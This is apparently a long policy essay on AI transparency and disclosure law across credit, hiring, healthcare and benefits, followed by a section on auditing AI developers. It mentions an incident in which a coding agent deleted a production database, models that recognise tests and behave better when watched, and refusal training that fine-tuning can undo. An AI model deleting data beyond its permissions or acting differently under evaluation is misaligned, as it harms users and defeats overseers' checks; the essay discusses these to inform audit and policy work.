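She could not rely on any of this yet. Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged Colorado's earlier AI law and requested an injunction. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing that law or its replacement over anything that happens until 14 days after the court rules on the request, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended in October.

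*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares Colorado's rules with California's rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day. California covers a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, so a hiring system falls outside the rules if a recruiter understands its score, weighs it with other information and has the authority to overrule it. Colorado would still cover that system as long as the score had more than a trivial effect on the outcome. Small firms and nonprofits are also generally covered in Colorado but not in California. However, people covered by California's rules get more than people in Colorado do, including a detailed notice in advance and, in most cases, either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human, whichever the business decides to offer.

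In Europe she has the same data protection rights as she had against the bank, because the GDPR applies across sectors. She can lose those rights there too if a recruiter is involved in the decision. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in protection in 2023, when it held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

### The waiting room

US federal law probably doesn't require the hospital to tell her that the score exists. The rules mainly cover what developers tell regulators and clinicians.

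Explainability affects whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the score. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinicians from the definition of a medical device, provided that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely mainly on them. A readable scorecard may therefore be exempt from FDA review when a neural network doing the same job would not be. The FDA interpreted this exclusion more broadly in guidance issued in January 2026. For software that still counts as a device, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding transparency principles in 2024, which recommend clear information on a device's purpose, performance and limits.

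A separate federal rule covers predictive tools that come with certified health-records software. Since January 2025 developers have had to give hospital users 31 items of information about each tool, including details of its training data and testing. In December 2025 the health department proposed abolishing the requirement.

Some states do require disclosure to patients. Texas requires health-care providers to disclose that they use AI in treatment, but not to explain its output. Colorado's law mostly exempts hospitals covered by federal health-privacy rules, and Davis Wright Tremaine reports that providers will have to give only a general notice about their use of advanced technologies. In the EU and the UK, the rules on automated decisions usually don't apply if a nurse plays a real part in the decision. The woman who waited five hours therefore has the weakest claim to an explanation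 of the four, though she may have suffered the worst harm.

### The benefits office

The duty to give reasons for stopping a benefit predates the software that scores claims. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state cannot cut off welfare payments without first giving the recipient notice of its reasons and the chance of a hearing. A benefits office must therefore explain itself before it acts, while a bank can explain afterwards. But the office has to justify its decision, not the score. If an officer checked a claim only because of its score, and then found undeclared earnings, the office can cite the earnings in its letter and leave out the score.

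French law deals more directly with the software. An official decision based on algorithmic processing must include a notice of this, and the person affected can ask for the main rules the system follows. In the UK, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public. The record describes what the tool does, what data it uses and how staff use its output. The requirement is government policy, not statute, and does not cover local councils. Departments do not notify the claimant, so she would have to search the register and work out which tool had affected her claim.

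### Information for regulators, clinicians and the public

Much AI disclosure never reaches the person a system has scored. A bank that refuses an applicant should also have files on how it designed, tested and monitored its scoring model, but these are for its own managers and government examiners. US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on this in April 2026. The new guidance is looser. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, says that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow the guidance. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They left out generative AI and AI agents because they considered them too new, and planned to ask for public comment on them. If a bank replaced its scoring model with an agent, it would still owe the applicant reasons for a refusal, but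 regulators would have no tailored guidance on how the bank should check that the agent's reasons were sound.

Developers of the largest general-purpose models must disclose information to the public. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act sets similar duties from January 2027. Neither law gives individuals a right to an explanation.

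| Sector | Who is told | What | When | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit (US) | The applicant | Principal reasons for refusal | Within 30 days of a complete application | CFPB and other federal agencies; applicants can sue |
| Banking models (US) | The bank's managers and examiners | Design, testing, limits, monitoring | Before and during use | Nobody directly, since the guidance is not binding |
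| Medical devices (US) | The FDA, then clinicians | Purpose, performance, limits | Before sale and in the labelling | FDA |
| Road vehicles (EU) | The approval authority | Safety design and test evidence | Before sale | National approval authorities |
| Road vehicles (US) | The federal regulator | Makers certify their own vehicles; the regulator gets crash reports | Mostly after a crash | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration |
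| Hiring (New York City) | The candidate | That a tool will be used, and what it assesses | Ten business days before use | City consumer and worker protection department |
| Hiring (Colorado) | The candidate | The decision and the system's role; reasons under draft rules | Within 30 days, from 2027 | State attorney general |
| Public administration (US) | The claimant | Reasons and the right to a hearing | Before benefits stop | Courts and supervising agencies |
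| Public administration (UK) | The public | A published record of the tool | Once the tool is in use | Central government, without a regulator |
| General-purpose models (EU) | Regulators, firms building on the model, the public | Technical documentation; a public summary of training data | Since August 2025 for new models | The EU's AI Office |
| General-purpose models (California) | The public | Safety framework and model reports | At or before release | State attorney general |

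### The EU's attempt at common rules

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the main attempt to put all of this into one statute. It bans a few practices, sets duties for general-purpose models, and requires certain disclosures, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. Its heaviest duties fall on two groups of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring, hiring, eligibility for public benefits and emergency triage, so it covers all four of the woman's decisions. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

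Article 13 requires the provider, the Act's word for the developer that markets a system, to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret and use its output properly. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight, and explain how to collect its logs. If the benefits office didn't read these instructions before sending out the model's scores, an investigator could use the instructions to show what the office should have known.

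Article 86 lets an affected person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This right is wider than the GDPR right in one important way, because it can apply even when a human is involved in the decision. But it covers only the uses listed in Annex III (except critical infrastructure) and decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A patient misdiagnosed by an AI scanner that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device has no right to an explanation under Article 86. The article also does not require principal reasons in the American sense. A bank might argue that "the score contributed to our decision, which turned mainly on affordability" is enough, and no court has settled how much more it must provide.

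Most of this has yet to take effect. The high-risk duties were due on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2027 for products. In July 2026 an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the delay covers the sections of the Act on classification, requirements and operators' duties. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But it depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are delayed, so she would struggle to use it before December 2027.

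Even then, the requirements will not cover many systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a listed system on the market before 2 December 2027 has to meet them only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not they are modified. A bank could keep using an old, unmodified scoring model for years, and an investigator in 2029 might find that the model's developer never had to write Article 13 instructions.

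Late technical standards explain much of the delay. The Act states its requirements in general terms ("sufficiently transparent"), and standards bodies are supposed to turn them into requirements that engineers can test. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard gets a rebuttable presumption of compliance. The European Commission requested these standards in 2023, but the standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline, and the set was still incomplete when Parliament voted in June 2026. The Commission must now also request unified standards that cover both the AI Act and the product-safety laws. It published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk in May 2026, and the final version is due by August 2027. The new dates for the high-risk duties are fixed, so those duties will start even if the standards are late again.

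The common rules also leave much to each sector. Most of the Act has never applied to cars and aircraft, and it relies on their own safety laws to take up its requirements. The Omnibus did the same for machinery, and the Commission can now limit the Act's duties where a product law already contains equivalent ones. Financial supervisors will police banks' use of high-risk AI. Several countries had not yet named all their authorities by the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

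### Why uniform rules have not come

Disclosure rules differ between sectors partly because the people who read the disclosures need different information. A rejected borrower wants to know what to correct or improve. A bank examiner wants error rates, and a busy nurse needs to know within a few seconds when to ignore an AI system's score. A file that satisfied the examiner would not help the borrower or the nurse.

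Disclosure rules also differ because some harms are easier to reverse than others. A lender can reconsider a refused loan later, so a letter explaining the refusal is of some use. An explanation cannot undo a pedestrian's injuries after a car has hit them, so European vehicle and device rules mainly require evidence before sale.

Legal history probably matters more than either. Congress passed the credit-reasons rule to expose discrimination, and the credit-reporting notice mainly so that people could find errors in their files. The hearing before a benefits cut comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process. The AI Act is structured like a product-safety law, so most of its disclosure duties require manufacturers to inform professional users. During the negotiations, Parliament pressed for Article 86, which was not in the Commission's proposal. Each of these rules has its own regulator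 and case law, and a uniform rule would have to replace some of both or be added to them.

Colorado's 2024 law required risk management and impact assessments for high-risk systems in every covered sector. The state replaced it before it took effect, after complaints that it was too complex, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects the retreat with federal pressure and the EU's own delay. The new law makes many allowances for existing law. Insurers that follow Colorado's insurance rules on algorithms generally count as compliant, schools can use their existing student-record procedures, and a lender's federal notice is enough if it also contains what Colorado requires.

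The US also lacks agreement on which level of government should decide. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported the president's order against state AI laws in December 2025, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Six months later, states were regulating more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan House draft that would bar states for three years from "targeting the development of AI models" and make large developers disclose catastrophic risks. It is not clear that this ban would affect notices from banks and employers, which deploy models rather than develop them. One safety group, quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), thought the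 draft did too little about the dangers. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws.

Federal agencies have meanwhile been reducing some of their oversight. Under a CFPB rule of April 2026, lenders no longer face federal credit-discrimination claims based only on a policy's unequal effects. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) criticises the rule. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* points out that many state laws still allow such claims, and that Massachusetts has settled with a student lender partly over AI models that could have had unequal effects. A national lender therefore still has to study how its model affects different groups.

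### Sector rules or a common minimum?

The case for sector rules is fairly strong. They use existing institutions, and a regulator that has spent decades reading crash data or clinical trials will recognise a bad safety file faster than a new AI office. Overlapping duties also cost money and may not inform anyone. Business groups told Colorado's attorney general in October that the draft rules might conflict with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that several provisions go beyond the statute, and asks for at least twelve months to comply after the rules are final. The Chamber has an interest in delay, but it is right that the state had published no estimate of the cost. Consumer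 groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules in the same proceedings.

Sector rules fail people whose cases fall between sectors or in a sector with weak rules. An explanation is no less valuable after a five-hour wait in an emergency department than after a refused credit card. The different tests for human involvement also reward firms for putting an employee nominally in charge. A general-purpose model can be used in every sector at once, while its developer writes different documents for each sector and none where no rule applies.

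A common rule for "consequential decisions" would still not have covered the PocketOS incident, in which an agent deleted a database. The deletion was not a decision about a person's loan, job or treatment, so Colorado's law would not have required notice to the car rental firms. Coding is also not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Agents will often cause harm this way, without making a decision about a particular person.

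A sensible minimum rule would therefore be triggered by the harm rather than by the type of decision. When an AI system has contributed to a serious adverse outcome, the deployer should have to tell the affected person that it was used, which system and version it was, what it produced or did, and whom to ask for more information. Rules on principal reasons, clinical performance and crash evidence can stay with the sectors that have the expertise to judge them. Colorado already requires deployers to name the system and its version on request, which may help an investigator more than a page of general description, because nobody can rerun the decision without knowing the version. The cost should be modest for any firm that keeps track of what it runs. Trade secrecy is a weak objection to disclosing a version number, but a stronger one to disclosing how the model works. Colorado's rule that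 a deployer must tell the person when it withholds something is a reasonable compromise.

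## How much do organisations disclose in practice, and what holds them back?

Disclosure rules help an investigator only if organisations follow them. New York City's Local Law 144 gives some of the best evidence on whether they do. Since July 2023 it has covered employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. These employers must notify candidates, have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, and post a summary of the results on their websites.

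### New York's hiring audits

The auditor compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and races, and of each combination of the two. For a tool that selects people, the measure is

impact ratio of a group = selection rate of that group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool passes 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 30% and 21%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, but a ratio below 0.8 is a customary warning sign in federal discrimination cases, so an employer that publishes 0.7 may be giving evidence to a rejected applicant's lawyer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says that the city's rules (2024) leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect.

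The law requires an employer to publish an audit only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached in another way. For example, an employer that gives the software's score a weight of 40%, and an interview and a work sample 30% each, must publish an audit. Another employer using the same software doesn't have to if it gives the score 30% and the other two 35% each. Outsiders can't see the weights, and each employer judges for itself whether the law applies. Fisher Phillips notes that employers can legitimately avoid the law's requirements by ensuring that human managers play the predominant role.

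For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for employers' audit reports and notices to candidates in autumn 2023. They searched as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit report.

About 95% of the employers had no audit on their websites, but they were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer without a posted audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be withholding an unflattering audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up emails, 23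 said that the law did not apply to them. The sample came largely from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it is a poor guide to warehouses or shops. A later search by Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024, and audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

The city department that enforces the law missed problems even in audits that employers had published. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also placed test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the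 department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was advised to complain to the employer.

All 32 companies had published something, so the Comptroller's figure of 17 comes entirely from employers that had at least tried to comply. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is weak reassurance, because it mostly waited for complaints while the hotline was misdirecting them. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It has since gained money and staff under a new commissioner, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement.

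### Models, agents and medical devices

Developers of general-purpose models vary widely in how much they publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the computing power it used for training or names the outsiders who tested its model for risks. The researchers used reports prepared by the companies, except for six companies whose information they gathered themselves. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

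The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Some of the latest fall may be because the researchers rewrote the indicators and added companies. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies were most opaque about training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release. The lack of information about use makes it harder for an investigator to find out after an incident whether the same thing has happened to other customers.

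Developers disclose even less about the safety of agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records public information about 30 prominent agents, including eight items on safety for each. Of those 240 safety entries, 135 were empty. The researchers found nothing about testing by outsiders for 23 of the agents. Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it. A document about Claude alone would not have covered the tools and credentials that mattered in the PocketOS deletion. An empty entry means that the researchers found no public information, and the developer may still have run tests. However, the researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, and companies sent substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

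Public summaries of AI medical devices also disclose little, even though the FDA reviews the devices before sale. One group of researchers scored the summaries of 1,012 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by the end of 2024, looking for 17 kinds of information about how developers built each model and how well it worked. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. Scores improved by only 0.88 points after the FDA issued good-practice principles in 2021. Hospitals and injured patients can therefore look up little about these devices, though the FDA itself receives far more information than the summaries contain.

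Evidence from clinical trials is also scarce. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* is a census of devices cleared up to December 2025. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports from it that 34 devices had a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time, and that 12 had posted results. An older and much smaller study, *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, examined 14 medical AI products. Public documents for all 14 described their inputs and outputs, but documents for only five gave the locations of the training data. Without those locations, a patient whom a system misdiagnosed can't begin to find out whether it was trained on data from people like them.

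### Trade secrets

Companies often say that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. The EU Court of Justice considered such a claim in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the case of the Austrian customer who could not get a €10 phone contract. IBM's score suggests that a developer can disclose a great deal and stay in business, though a company with a leading model has more to lose.

*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) says that the customer, known as CK, had a good credit score, which made the refusal hard to understand. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, the firm behind the automated assessment, how it had reached its result. The firm told her little, citing trade secrecy. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that an Austrian court found the firm had broken the GDPR, at least by failing to justify why it could not tell her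 more. The dispute continued over what the firm had to hand over in practice, and in February 2022 another Austrian court referred that question to the EU Court.

According to the EU Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation the court requires must let a person understand and challenge the decision, but it does not automatically include the algorithm. If a company thinks even this explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer gets to see, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025). Antunes (2025) argues in *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* that laws that automatically protect trade secrets from disclosure now need revision.

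This seems a fair compromise, since the company no longer judges its own claim and its competitors still learn nothing. But it is slow, and the EU Court took three years to answer in a dispute over €10 a month. The authority also has to understand what the company gives it, which is hard if the secret is a large neural network. And the ruling covers only automated decisions about individuals, so PocketOS could not have used it to demand records from Cursor.

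### Security and personal data

Security is a good reason to withhold some details. If a developer published the exact phrases that its agent's filter blocks, attackers would rewrite their instructions to avoid them. A benefits office has a similar reason not to publish the precise threshold at which it investigates a claim. But an attacker gains almost nothing from the date of a security test or the number of serious faults that the testers found. HubSpot, which sells software for building business agents, reports that an outside firm tried to break into its system, yet Staufer and colleagues found neither the method nor the results. California's SB 53 offers a sensible middle course. Developers may redact their published safety documents to protect security or trade secrets, but they must keep the full version for five years and describe and justify what they removed, so that an investigator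 at least knows what to ask for.

Other people's personal data is a harder problem, because the best way to check a decision is often to compare it with decisions about others. CK might have wanted to see how Dun & Bradstreet had scored customers with similar records, but those customers have data protection rights too. The EU Court applied the same procedure to their data as to trade secrets, so an authority can examine the data without passing it on.

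Publishing totals instead of individual records usually protects privacy, except in small groups, whose members may be recognisable. But leaving small groups out removes information about them. New York lets employers omit any racial or ethnic group that makes up less than 2% of the audit data, though for statistical reasons, not privacy. The reports that Wright and colleagues collected left out 20% of impact ratios under this rule, most of them for Indigenous groups.

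### Fear of lawsuits

An honest disclosure can be used as evidence against the organisation that made it. Of the 386 impact ratios in the New York reports, only nine were below 0.8. Nearly all of the tools may have been that fair, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, possibly most, fall below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories. This is what one would expect to see if employers were hiding bad results, though it doesn't prove that they are.

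Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not publishing at $547,500 a year, and argue that a discrimination case could cost far more. But the settlement they cite was for $365,000, less than the maximum fine. A stronger version of their argument is that the city's enforcement gave employers little reason to expect any fine, whereas every rejected applicant could find a published ratio of 0.7. A legislature could encourage publication by limiting the use of published audits in court, though this would disadvantage people the tool had harmed. It could also increase the expected fine for not publishing.

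### Suppliers who don't tell deployers enough

Some deployers have little to disclose because their supplier has told them little. Most New York employers lease their hiring tools, and neither they nor their auditors typically have access to the vendor's training data or the tool's inner workings. Yet the law places its duties on employers alone, partly because the city has no power over software firms based elsewhere. The 18 employers that had posted audits had only 13 different reports, since some published the same report as their vendor. Such a report may contain very little information about how the tool treats one employer's own applicants.

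Agents make this worse because the supplier and the deployer each lack information that the other may have. A business that builds an agent on HubSpot's platform cannot inspect the underlying model, and HubSpot cannot foresee every way its customers will use the agent. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product that neither side fully controls or sees. After an incident, each could truthfully say that the other had the missing facts. Deployers can demand better information in their contracts, but a small firm buying a standard subscription has no real bargaining power, so a duty on the supplier to provide that information would help it more.

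### Does anyone read the disclosures?

Even full compliance might not help the people whom disclosure is supposed to protect. After an hour of training, the Cornell students still clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit report, often without success. Only 31% of the documents they flagged as possible audit reports were audit reports. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Applicants also could not compare the software with human recruiters, because no law requires employers to publish how biased their recruiters are. The researchers did not test whether real applicants understood the reports, but applicants are unlikely to do much better with a table of impact ratios than students who had been taught what to look for.

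The usual reply is that disclosures are for regulators, journalists and researchers, who can read them on everyone else's behalf, and some evidence supports this. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported on five companies' results for a legal news service soon after the law took effect. Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union collected many more, and the city drew its 32 companies from their publications. Wan and colleagues say that the first edition of their index, in 2023, contributed to the EU AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models.

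Disclosure requirements can also change behaviour before anyone reads a disclosure. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that some employers had stopped using the tools, even without enforcement. It is unknown whether their applicants are better off, because human recruiters may be more biased than the software.

The reply is persuasive only if the expert readers are competent and have disclosures to read. New York's department reviewed the same 32 companies as the Comptroller and missed nearly everything the Comptroller found. Wright and colleagues recommend a common register with a standard format, and a law that covers any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give the result. If employers keep their discretion, those that consider themselves exempt should have to file a signed statement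 explaining why. A missing entry would then be a violation that a clerk could spot, and an investigator could question whoever signed a false statement.

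## What can audits and technical documents establish before anything goes wrong?

Suppose PocketOS had asked an auditor, shortly before its coding agent deleted the production database, to assess the claim that the agent could not delete customers' data unless a person approved. The auditor would probably have seen no deletions while watching the agent work through a few hundred programming tasks, but could have found the claim false in an afternoon by asking for a list of every credential the agent could reach and what each one allowed.

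In an audit, an outsider checks a claim against evidence. How much the audit can establish depends mostly on how precise the claim is and what the auditor is allowed to see. Audits of AI developers are still new, and the companies being audited set most of the terms.

### An audit, step by step

An auditor needs a claim that could turn out to be false. "Our agent is safe" is too vague to test, but the sentence about deletions is specific enough. Developers of the most advanced models seldom make claims that specific. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, so it is premature to talk about auditing them.

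Some of the most detailed reviews so far come from METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers, and that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was therefore very low. METR (2026) published a review of that argument in May. For the review, METR had Anthropic's report, the model's public documentation and its own tests of the length of software tasks that various Claude models could complete.

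METR then examined the evidence for the claim. Anthropic's models scored too close to the maximum on most of its autonomy tests for the results to be very informative. Anthropic had therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR. Those employees may well have known what the model could do, but they were judging their own employer's product, and outsiders can't repeat the survey as they could a test.

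METR followed its original review of Anthropic's report with an updated one that anticipated changes to the report. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version to match, and committed to publishing again if the revision materially affected its opinions.

An opinion can also support a company's conclusion but dispute part of the reasoning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's report with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave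 a central estimate just below 2, which it described as more likely too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. The public wording was accurate, but "roughly two" would have told readers more, and only someone who had seen the private version could have pointed this out.

### What each kind of access can support

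*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access, each of which supports different claims: access to a system's outputs, to its internals, and to information about how a company built and used it.

| Access | What the auditor can do | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Choose inputs and read the results | "The system fails on this input" | "The system has no hidden faults" |
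| The model's internals | Search for weaknesses mathematically, retrain the model, read its internal activity | "We retrained the model and the dangerous ability did not return" | "The company followed its own release rules" |
| Staff and company records | Read code, data, test reports and decisions; interview employees | "The company ran this test before release and acted on the result" | "The model will behave well in a new situation" |

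While lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check a system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes a more careful case for output tests, treating them as the minimum for an informative audit. Auditors can repeat them easily, and they record what the actual system does, which a company's description may get wrong.

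A language model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Output tests assess the product as a whole, so if a filter catches every dangerous answer, an auditor who sees only the outputs can't tell what the model would do in another product without the filter.

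Developers often train a model to refuse dangerous requests without removing the knowledge it would need to answer them. An auditor with access to the model's internals can test for this by training it further on a small set of examples (fine-tuning). If a little fine-tuning brings the answers back, the model still had the dangerous knowledge. This test matters most when customers can fine-tune the model themselves or when someone might steal it.

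Casper and colleagues give another example, in which an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot adjusts its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Output tests can only collect cases in which it did or didn't. With access to the model's internals, the auditor can train a probe on them to guess the user's politics. If the probe fails, the model probably isn't using that information, though a weak probe can miss information that is present. The researchers acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

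Staff and records are often the most valuable sources for deciding who is responsible for a harm, because only they can show that a developer knew of a fault before releasing the model. They also cover risks that arise before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught recent incidents that began much earlier in development, and that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo Research tests models for signs that they are working against their developers, and it promotes its work partly by stressing the need for access to staff and records. The argument is still sound, since no test of Claude would have revealed where PocketOS kept its tokens.

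*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the leading developers, calls this kind of mistake an abstraction error, in which an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. Miles Brundage of the institute AVERI led the paper.

Developers object to deeper access mainly because it could leak their models or trade secrets. Auditors can reduce that risk by working on the developer's premises and machines, or by sending in tests that run on the model without anyone copying it. Companies already let outsiders inspect confidential files before a merger, but the methods for AI are less mature. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a way to protect both the model and the auditor's tests, but so far only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

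### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 tasks at random from the work its agent will do, runs a separate test on each, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^10,000. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean run would have been a one-in-twenty event:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 3/10,000

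For a large number of tests n, the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but these tests cannot rule out a rate of 3 in 10,000, which is 300 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean tests.

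An auditor's report of "no failures in 10,000 tests" should specify whether each test was a single action or a whole session. An agent may take 200 actions in one session. If the developer tested single actions and the failure rate is 3 in 10,000 per action, the chance of at least one failure in a session is 1 − 0.9997^200, or about 6%.

The failure rate in real use can also exceed the bound, because the formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, and usually neither is quite true. If the 10,000 tests are really 100 situations, each reworded 100 times, and the agent handles all versions of a situation alike, the developer has only about 100 independent tests. The bound rises to 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million uses.

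Tests may also leave out a situation. Suppose 1% of real sessions involve a credential mismatch like the one PocketOS's agent met, the test set contains none, and the agent does something destructive in one in ten of those sessions. That makes 1,000 failures in a million sessions, more than three times the bound, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal the cause. Attackers raise the failure rate further by looking for inputs that cause failures and using them repeatedly.

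Some language models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, can recognise a test and may behave better because of it, a problem that doesn't arise with brakes or X-ray machines. Apollo Research lists this evaluation awareness among the main reasons for giving outsiders deeper access.

A control outside the model can reduce harm even if nobody knows the model's failure rate. If a 48-hour hold let customers reverse 99 of every 100 mistaken deletions, 300 failures would cause three losses. An auditor could test the hold directly, and would need to check that it covered every way to request a deletion, which Railway's hold did not.

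### Who pays, who chooses the scope and who may redact

New York employers pay the firms that audit their hiring software. The outsiders who assess the largest AI developers mostly avoid this financial dependence. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for this work, though companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and free use of their models. OpenAI offers to pay outside testers, but states in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that the payment never depends on the results and that some testers decline it.

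Evaluators can depend on AI companies for more than money. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators exclude anyone who holds its shares or depends on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI developers. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. He also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

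The objection about withdrawal seems more serious than the one about social ties. METR disclosed those ties and still disagreed publicly with Anthropic about the warning threshold. But an auditor that needs the company's permission to return has a reason to be tactful, however honest its staff are.

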